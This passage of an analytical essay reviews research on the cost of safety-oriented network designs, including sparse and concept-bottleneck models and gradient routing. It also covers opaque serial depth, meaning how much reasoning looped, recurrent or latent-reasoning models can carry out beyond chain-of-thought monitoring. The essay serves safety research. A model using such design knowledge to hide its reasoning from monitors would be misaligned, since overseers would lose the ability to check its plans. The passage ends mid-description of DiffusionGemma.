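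Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that the chart may not correct for this. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so the chart may understate progress before 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026.

Anthropic's figures suggest that leading models don't always need enormous training runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far fewer. These models could still be large. A network with K3's active size could train on about 160 trillion tokens within that limit, and its total size could be almost anything.

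None of these figures shows how much of the recent gain came from architecture. They also can't show a move away from large networks that learn from text, because they measure how well such networks predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that this measure misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning after learning to predict text.

AI assistants could still make neglected designs easier to test by writing the fast chip software that unusual architectures lack. That would weaken one cause of the lock-in that Hooker describes. But large experiments would remain expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design that helps only at scale may look unimpressive in a small test. MiniMax had the opposite problem, with hybrids that did well in small tests but fell behind in larger ones.

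Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would slow AI-driven research only slightly if companies could not add computing power, because they probably compare their methods every few months, when their budgets have not grown much. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a year's progress looks like a 3.3-fold gain by the usual measure and a 2.5-fold gain if both years' methods get the same computation. The argument is reasonable for a steady stream of improvements, but a replacement for the transformer might be one rare jump, which a year of many small experiments could easily miss.

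### The price of finished work

Customers care more about the cost of completing a task than the cost of a token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the average cost per task across nine tests of useful work. GLM-5.2 cost $0.47 per task and scored 51, K3 cost $0.95 and scored 57, and Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 and scored 60. These figures are prices, so they include any profit the companies make, and they also depend on how much each model writes. The cloud company Fireworks retrained K3 to reason more briefly, which saves money without changing the architecture.

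A model with a higher price per task can cost less overall if it fails less often. Suppose one model costs $0.47 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, and another costs $2.75 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person has to fix each failure, the second model is cheaper overall when a fix costs more than about $23. For a routine request that someone can simply repeat, the first model is much cheaper.

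The economic premise is therefore strongest in its most modest form, that developers have to make finished work cheap. This currently favours networks with a very large total size and a small active share for hard and varied work, and often favours small networks for narrow, repetitive work. There is much less evidence that costs favour a large active size, since the leading open models have grown for years without one. Cannell was right to expect capable networks to store a great deal, but running costs have pushed developers to use as little of it as they can for each token.

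## What networks designed for safety lose in performance

A safer design has to compete on price with the networks that are cheapest to run. Anthropic's newest classifiers are added around a finished model and raise its running cost by about 1%. Changing the network itself has usually cost more, with measured increases ranging from almost nothing to a factor of 1,000.

Most of these experiments are meant to make a network readable, so that people can check how it reaches its answers. A few are meant to make it separable, so that developers can remove dangerous knowledge after training.

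### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neuron (one of the numbers inside a feed-forward layer) often stands for several different things, which makes the network hard to read. One neuron in an image network, for example, may respond to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, so that the features overlap. The overlaps cause only occasional errors, because most features are absent from any given input. If this explanation is right, superposition helps the network, and removing it should worsen its performance.

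Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early remedy in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers with SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), which weakens a neuron's output when other neurons are similarly active. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, while each number in (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter. A feature therefore stays near full strength only if it is represented mostly by one neuron.

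On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the list after SoLU, made the model perform like an ordinary one within about 5% of its size and slowed training by less than 1%. In blind tests on models of up to 40 layers, evaluators quickly found a plausible meaning for about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the figures were 42% and 33%.

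The normalisation step probably let superposition back in. When SoLU shrinks a list because its features are spread out, normalisation enlarges the list again, so the hidden features still reach the next layer. Anyone who looked only at the strongest signals would miss them. Elhage and colleagues' test relied on the text that activated each neuron most strongly, so they later became more pessimistic about it. SoLU is good evidence that superposition is useful to a network, but poor evidence that a network can be made readable without losing performance.

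### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it hard to spread a feature across many neurons.

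A second program finds the circuit behind a particular skill by searching for the smallest set of parts that can still do the task with everything else held at its average value. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

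The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should dilute that average, and the model did close too few brackets when given one. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a diagram of it, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

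Across 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They also struggled to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day to explain.

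Work from 2026 supports the basic finding but weakens some of the explanations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. A replication posted on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits on two of three language tasks and a less consistent gain on the third. It then tested the search program on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The program found a circuit of only about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule.

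In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. Many searches found only that shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right about 81% of the time on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. This fault in the search method may be fixable, but for now an overseer could be reassured by a small, clear circuit that shows a mechanism the model doesn't use.

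These disadvantages have not shrunk much either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists the heavy computing requirements and the limit of tens of millions of non-zero weights as unsolved problems.

### Letting only a few features through

Another approach takes less compute. It keeps the weights dense and limits how many signals can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active pass on a signal. The researchers had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for this model's neurons, compared with 60.5% for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally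 well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the sparse model, designed to be easier to read, needed feed-forward layers roughly eight times as wide to match an ordinary model's performance. They stress a smaller figure, which compares two sparse models: one with eight active neurons needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to perform as well as one with 64 active.

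*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design on networks of up to 1.3 billion weights. Before each feed-forward block, the network must rewrite its internal list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary of features. The block receives only those entries, so it can't act on anything the dictionary leaves out.

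Storing such a dictionary in every layer would make the memory bottleneck much worse, so Mack and colleagues calculate each entry from its index number when the network needs it. Each position in an entry depends on certain binary digits of the index. It gets a plus sign if an even number of those digits are ones, and a minus sign if the number is odd. The index 5 is 101 in binary, so in entry 5 a position that depends on the first and last digits gets a plus, and one that depends only on the first gets a minus. The processor can do this without fetching anything from main memory.

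With this trick, training took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long per token as for an ordinary transformer. With stored dictionaries it took 3 to 16 times as long, and one model didn't fit in memory. The networks also learned more slowly, and the larger one needed 6.7 times as much text as its ordinary counterpart. Overall, Mack and colleagues estimate that a model of this size costs 8 to 14 times as much to train. A developer with a $100 million training run would have to spend roughly another billion dollars, and few would do so voluntarily.

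The main alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained after an ordinary model to break that model's internal numbers into recognisable features. These features may not be the ones the model uses. Mack and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders look almost as interpretable on networks with random weights. On three standard tests, the parity design needed fewer feature edits to change the model's answer, which suggests that its features do affect the output. But its features scored lower on a test of how easily a language model could describe them.

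### Routing answers through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model first estimates how strongly certain named concepts apply, then calculates its answer from those estimates. In a strict version, nothing else can affect the answer. No list of concepts covers everything people write about, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this restriction can lose information the task needs.

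The start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight text-diffusion model with a looser version of this bottleneck, in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs first used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. After the model's last layer, a concept module splits the internal list h into three parts:

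h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model discovered itself, and e is whatever remains. The last step of the network only multiplies and adds, so each possible token's score splits into the same three parts. If the word "court" scores 9, for example, 4 points might come from named concepts such as legal proceedings, 3 from unnamed ones and 2 from the remainder.

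This split is exact, but that alone guarantees very little, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The three parts would add up even if the concepts explained nothing. The important question is how much of the score passes through k. Training randomly drops part of the remainder to reduce the model's reliance on it, and Madsen and colleagues report that more of the prediction passes through concepts in larger models. However, those concepts include the unnamed ones, which greatly outnumber the named ones and which people still have to interpret.

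The named concepts are also of mixed quality. Volunteers saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts and judged whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. When volunteers compared names for the same list of words, they rated the software's names slightly above names written by other people.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions. A concept's contribution does go into the final score, and adding or removing it changes what the model writes, which partly answers the objection. But a concept labelled "law" could also come to carry unrelated information. To limit this, training sometimes replaces the model's estimates with the correct labels.

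The module comes after all the ordinary layers, which is a more serious limit for safety. It can show that the concept of legal proceedings raised the score for "court", but not why the earlier layers activated that concept. If those layers computed a harmful plan, the computation could be as opaque as in any other transformer.

It is hard to isolate how much performance a network loses by being designed for safety. Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept module from that of the shorter training. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation and found a "small, fixed scaling offset". The offset is in the exponents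 that describe how the best model size and amount of text grow with computation, so it doesn't directly measure lost performance. Still, they found no sign that the loss gets worse with scale.

The module itself holds 4% of Steerling's weights, and labelling the text added around 3% to the training compute, not counting the work of building the concept list. Guide Labs ran a labelling model with 0.6 billion weights over 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^21 operations by the usual rule of two operations per weight per token. Training Steerling took roughly 6 × 10^22. Together, the module and labelling need far less extra compute than a weight-sparse network, but they also reveal much less of the model's computation.

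### Knowledge that developers can cut out

Some dangers come from particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious. A developer can filter that material out of the training data, but filters make mistakes. A filter that catches 95% of ten million documents on a dangerous subject would leave half a million in the data.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes deciding in advance where in the network each kind of text can be learned. Ordinary training changes a weight by −ηg, where g is the gradient (how the error responds to that weight) and η is the size of the step. Gradient routing multiplies the change by a mask m, which depends on both the text and the weight's position:

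change = −η × m × g

For text on virology, a developer could set m to 1 in a small reserved region and to 0 everywhere else. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction, but training on that text updates only the weights in the reserved region. After training, the developer sets that region's weights to zero.

This can also work on text that the labels missed. Once the reserved region predicts virology well, an unlabelled document on the subject produces only small errors, so the rest of the network learns little from it. With filtering, every missed document trains the whole network.

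Shilov, Cloud and colleagues described a later variant, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They used it to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it gave a better balance between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest than data filtering did. It also did better than an earlier form of gradient routing.

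Retraining the models on the removed subject tested how completely the knowledge had gone, since knowledge that is only hidden tends to return quickly. The paper's model needed seven times as many training steps to recover as one treated with RMU, a method that trains a finished model to forget. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

If the labels were perfect, filtering would be simpler than gradient routing and at least as thorough, since the model would never see the dangerous text. Gradient routing would still have one practical advantage, since a single training run yields two models. A company could give the complete model to approved biologists and the reduced one to everyone else, instead of blocking most biology questions as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

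The method has limits. The models in these tests were tiny by current standards, and biology is easier to label than a tendency to deceive. Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge, so removing virology may make answers about vaccines worse. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge, or read it in a document the user supplies.

### How the costs change with scale and hardware

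| Change to the network | Largest scale tested | What it gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with extra normalisation | 50 billion weights | 60% of neurons had a plausible meaning instead of 35%; 42% instead of 33% at the largest size | Training under 1% slower, no clear loss of ability |
| Most weights set to zero | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
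| Eight active neurons per layer | Five layers, children's stories | Descriptions predicted neurons with 87% accuracy instead of 61% | Feed-forward layers eight times as wide |
| Parity bottleneck | 1.3 billion weights | Feed-forward blocks can use only listed features | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Concept module (Steerling) | 8 billion weights | Each score splits into named, unnamed and remaining parts | Within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |
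| Selective gradient masking | A few hundred million weights | Removed knowledge takes seven times as many steps to relearn as after RMU | Less general ability lost than with filtering, if labels contain errors |

The table suggests that the performance loss depends largely on how much of the network a design makes readable. SoLU and Steerling lose little, but both leave much of the network hidden. Weight-sparse transformers expose almost everything and lose the most.

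The effect of scale is less clear. The parity design needed 9.4 times as much text as an ordinary model at 205 million weights and 6.7 times as much at 1.3 billion, so its disadvantage may shrink with scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Steerling's module would also take up a smaller share of a larger model. In weight-sparse networks, adding weights while keeping the same number non-zero improved both ability and readability. However, SoLU's benefit held steady up to 40 layers and then mostly disappeared at 64, which is the main reason to be cautious about extrapolating. Kimi K3 stores about 350 times as many weights as Steerling and over 2,000 times as many as the largest parity model, so the performance losses from these designs are all unknown at the scale that matters most.

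Part of the performance loss comes from using chips designed for dense arithmetic, as one would expect from Hooker's hardware lottery. In the sparsest OpenAI models, 999 out of 1,000 multiplications are by zero, but a GPU normally performs them all. It can skip the zeros only by using its general-purpose circuits, which on an Nvidia H100 perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the circuits that multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros was faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were non-zero.

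A special chip would help, but Gao and colleagues doubt that it could close the gap. A chip can move the numbers in dense tables in large, regular blocks and reuse them, while a sparse network needs wiring that can connect any weight to any circuit, which takes up space. Training a sparse network also requires calculating updates for the zero weights, to decide which ones should become nonzero again. The parity design instead uses operations that GPUs already do well, and although it still needs a lot of computation, it needs far less than weight sparsity.

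### Using a readable model to explain an ordinary one

A readable network doesn't need to perform as well as ordinary networks if researchers use it only to study them. Leo Gao takes roughly this view of his own work. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he says that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" and that he accepts having to train special models only because the circuits are so clean.

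Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with "bridges", simple formulas that translate between the two models' internal numbers at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction.

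Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. A sparse copy of an entire leading model would be unaffordable, so Gao and colleagues suggest copying only a narrow part of its behaviour, such as deception or refusal. The developer would pay for this copy once, as a research expense, and customers would keep using the efficient model. The alignment tax would be much smaller than if everyone used a sparse model. But overseers would depend on the bridge being accurate in the situations where the large model might behave unusually, which are also the hardest to include in the bridge's training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits the dense model's own weights into sparse pieces, which is cheaper and needs no second model.

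Researchers can also use small readable models to test which tools to trust on large ones. Korznikov and colleagues know which features their sparse model uses, so they could check whether standard tools recover them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, sparse autoencoders scored 0.47 on average, while transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does rather than just reconstruct its output, scored 0.71. Researchers can apply this result to ordinary models without changing their architecture, although a tool that works on children's stories may still fail on a model that writes software.

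## How much reasoning an architecture can keep out of sight

Networks designed to be readable usually cost far more to run than ordinary ones. But ordinary transformers happen to have one useful safety property. If a problem takes a long series of steps, each building on the last, the model has to write some of them down.

This is because, within one pass, a token's list of numbers moves only from the first layer towards the last, and attention gives each layer only the numbers that earlier tokens had at the same stage. A result from layer 40 can therefore reach layer 5 only if the model writes it as a token and takes that token as new input. A 60-layer model can do a lot in parallel within each layer, but it gets only 60 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it has to write something. Anyone monitoring the chain of thought then has a chance to notice a long plan, but a short one can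 stay hidden.

### Measuring the longest hidden path

The number of layers is only a rough guide to how much a model can do in one pass, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind borrow a stricter measure from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. They treat a network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that run in parallel don't add to the depth, so it is roughly the time the calculation would take with unlimited parallel processors.

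A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers construct a plausible one and report its depth as an upper bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

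1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This has a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at the same time. It adds the four products in two rounds, first in pairs and then the two sums, and replaces a negative result with zero. This has a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies its four inputs by weights and adds the products in two rounds, which has a depth of 3.

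The total depth is 9. Summing twice as many numbers takes only one more round, so making a network wider barely increases its depth, while adding layers increases it a lot.

The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the length of the longest path through its computation that doesn't pass through a point people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass, however many tokens the model writes.

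In Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion weights, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four layers attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Including the steps at the start and end, the model's total depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 for the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth. The largest model in the family, which has 27 billion weights, has a depth of at most 11,662.

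These bounds depend heavily on the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that takes seconds to calculate a bound, and it gives 5,728 for the smallest model because it misses some shortcuts. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lowers the bound for the same model to 1,954. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several of the original steps. Bounds for two models are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

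### Which points count as readable

The choice of readable points matters even more. To choose them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or considering how training shaped that information. If a model learned to imitate human writing, its words probably mean roughly what they appear to mean, but numbers it learned only because they were useful could mean anything. Reinforcement learning on hard problems also rewards written reasoning for being useful. The researchers think this effect is still weaker than the influence of human text, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change that.

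Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model. They call their version NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". Under this measure, a point is readable if the model first learned to imitate human material there, can output only tokens that had a meaning in that material, and hasn't been altered to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Human material includes code and images as well as prose.

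The rule is designed to exclude whether the text stays legible, so a model's NLS depth would stay the same even if its chain of thought turned into gibberish during reinforcement learning. A company can therefore know the figure in advance, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to follow the reasoning.

The two groups also disagree about some designs. In one such design, the model feeds a blend of several likely tokens back in as input instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the human text used to train the model contains no such blends. If the model took 1,000 steps this way, its depth would be 1,000 times as great under their view.

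### How depth grows with the design

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how quickly depth grows for different architectures. The last column of this table applies their formulas to a model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of about a million tokens. The column leaves out constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Design | How depth grows | Example |
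|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) | 1,920 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 12.6 million |
| Transformer with 10,000 unreadable thoughts | L × K × (log T + log D) | 19.2 million |
| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit | No limit |

Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the list for each token and K the number of unreadable thoughts. In a recurrent network, a hidden path can go up to the next layer or along to the next token, and a long text allows a million steps from token to token. With a permanent unreadable memory, each stored item can build on items from earlier conversations, so the hidden path can keep growing for as long as people use the system.

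Mixture-of-experts models seem to do well on this measure. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. This is probably because the experts in a layer run in parallel, so a developer can add many weights without lengthening the longest path.

However, the comparison isn't fair. The mixture-of-experts model's depth was calculated for 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, and Gemma's for 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. Per layer, Gemma is only 1.6 times as deep, and other design differences may explain part of that. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from the same program, with a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger dense version. The paper explains that the program counts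 a step that sorts tokens by expert to speed up the hardware. The model later undoes the sorting, so it adds nothing to the reasoning. A mixture of experts is therefore probably shallower only to the extent that it needs fewer layers.

### Whether hybrid models weaken the property

Sheffield and colleagues find that Mamba layers, and the delta layers in Kimi K3, increase depth only moderately, because their recurrence is linear. If the table's formula for recurrent networks applied to these layers, cost pressure would already have destroyed the property, since many of today's models are hybrids that use them.

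Suppose a layer's state is a single number, s, and at each token the layer halves it and adds an input. After the first token the state is ½s + x₁, and after the second it is ¼s + ½x₁ + x₂. Both formulas have the same form, a multiple of the old state plus a term that depends only on the inputs. One processor can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2 while another merges tokens 3 and 4, and the next round merges the two results. A million tokens take about 20 rounds instead of a million steps. The model still updates its state one token at a time when it generates text, but depth depends on the shallowest circuit for the same function, so the layer's depth is still only about 20 rounds.

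A general recurrence also applies a nonlinear function at every step, so the state becomes f(ws + x₁) and then f(w·f(ws + x₁) + x₂). Nobody knows a general way to skip steps in this calculation, so a network processing a long text could carry out a hidden calculation of a million steps.

K3's delta layers are also linear, but their state is a table, S. If we leave out the gradual fading of old contents, their update rule is (I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ, where k and v are the token's key and value, β is the strength of writing, and I is the table that leaves S unchanged when it multiplies S. The table that multiplies the old state and the table added to the result both depend only on the current token. Tokens can therefore merge in pairs as before, but each merge multiplies two tables instead of two numbers. If the tables are 128 numbers wide, a merge has a depth of about 8, and 20 rounds add up to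 160. An ordinary transformer layer has a depth of 89 for lists of D = 8,192 numbers and T = 1 million tokens, according to Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula, 4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17. This rough calculation fits their finding that K3 has much more depth per layer than most models.

They consider K3 somewhat worrying for this reason, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. That seems right, because merging tokens is mostly fixed bookkeeping, while an extra layer adds a new learned calculation. Results in K3 also still move only upwards through the layers, so the model can't return a result to its early layers without writing it down.

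Today's hardware helps preserve the property, because the linear recurrence that suits GPUs also keeps the hidden path short. The neuromorphic chips that Cannell expects would make step-by-step recurrence much more efficient, giving developers less reason to avoid it.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Other designs are meant to let a model reason without writing. A model that uses continuous thoughts feeds its final list of numbers from each pass, or a version of it, straight back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token. It repeats this several times before it goes back to writing words. Meta's COCONUT is the standard example. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this is appealing because one list can in principle represent several possible next steps, while a written token commits the model to one.

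This also saves time. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about ten continuous thoughts, while written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.5% better accuracy than strong earlier methods of this kind, with reasoning 27.2% shorter, and its method also beat written reasoning in the paper's experiments. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues reduced the computation for each reasoning step by replacing the conversion into token scores with a small component. Their models also became more likely to get at least one right answer in up to 32 attempts.

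These results are promising, but Koriagin and colleagues' larger model has about 3 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of K3's total. A difficult software project also needs far more than ten thoughts. If developers extended the method to 1,000 thoughts, Sheffield and colleagues would put its depth at 1,000 times that of a single pass.

Researchers disagree about whether people could learn to read such thoughts. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that simple edits to the thoughts consistently improved a model's results, and treats this as evidence that the thoughts carry meaning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns in its title against reading too much into observed patterns. Editing a thought to improve an answer is useful, but an overseer needs to know what the thought contains.

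### Layers that run more than once

Looped models, which run some or all of their layers more than once for each token, also lengthen the hidden path. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, points out that the model stores the weights of 22 layers but needs about as much computation and cache as a model with 44. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times. In the much larger GLM-5.4, the repeated layers add about 36% to the depth, if each layer adds the same amount.

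*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that loops generally lowered the prediction error of models with a billion weights but required extra arithmetic. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), an ordinary model produced text about three times as fast as a looped model with the same number of weights. A fair comparison is difficult because, as *SMELT* (2026) explains, adding loops without adding computation requires making the network narrower or removing layers. Either change also reduces how much the network can store.

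Developers of larger models have so far used few loops. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, is an exception. It averaged 32 loops in training and could run 64 afterwards. Nanbeige's developers settled on two because a third brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable. If larger models behave like Nanbeige's, looping will multiply their depth by only a small factor. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, a 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is no deeper than an ordinary 120-layer model.

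However, loops make it much easier to change a finished model's depth than ordinary layers do. *Closing the Loop* reports that converting a finished 1.7-billion-weight model from Alibaba into a looped one took only 0.5% of the computation used in its original training.

A small change to the cache could matter more than the number of loops. Normally, each loop has its own cache, so the first loop at a new token can read only what the first loop stored for earlier tokens. A LessWrong post, *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that some ways of sharing one cache between loops let the first loop also read what later loops stored for those tokens. The model can then continue a calculation from one token to the next without putting it into words, and its opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text. Sharing the cache saves memory, so cost pressure works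 against keeping that depth bounded. Nanbeige's developers halved the size of the cache by sharing it, but rejected the design because the model performed worse.

### The dispute over Astra

Looped models became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used them. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the NLS paper, wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable.

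Raschka notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, so it doesn't confirm the loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* calls the statement reassuring, since a 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Greenblatt replied that OpenAI might be able to increase the number of loops later.

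Even a doubling of depth would be large by past standards. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of their active size. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000.

Depth was also a poor guide to what Astra could do. The post on cache sharing describes one person's informal experiment, in which OpenAI's models worked through long chains of simple arithmetic and could write only the final answer. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as the next best model and seven times as many as GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but in versions of the test that ruled out the obvious ones, Astra still did about three times as well as the others. The experiment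 can't show whether Astra's lead came from loops, better training or a different way of counting depth.

Better training may partly explain how much a model can reason without writing out its steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models do this better when their base models are better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture had a similar effect. A model can therefore learn to do more reasoning with the same number of layers.

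Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, doubts that a depth limit in the current range guarantees much. Experts in circuit complexity told him that such a limit has to be very low to be useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems. But those results apply to circuits whose depth grows very slowly as problems get larger, and they can't be used to determine which plans would fit into 10,000 gates. Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs, especially when one is hundreds of times deeper than another.

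### What Google DeepMind found in DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model with a very high theoretical depth was harder to understand in practice. The model, DiffusionGemma, is a text-diffusion model from June 2026 that writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises all of them over up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that averages all the tokens the model is considering there, weighted by their probabilities.

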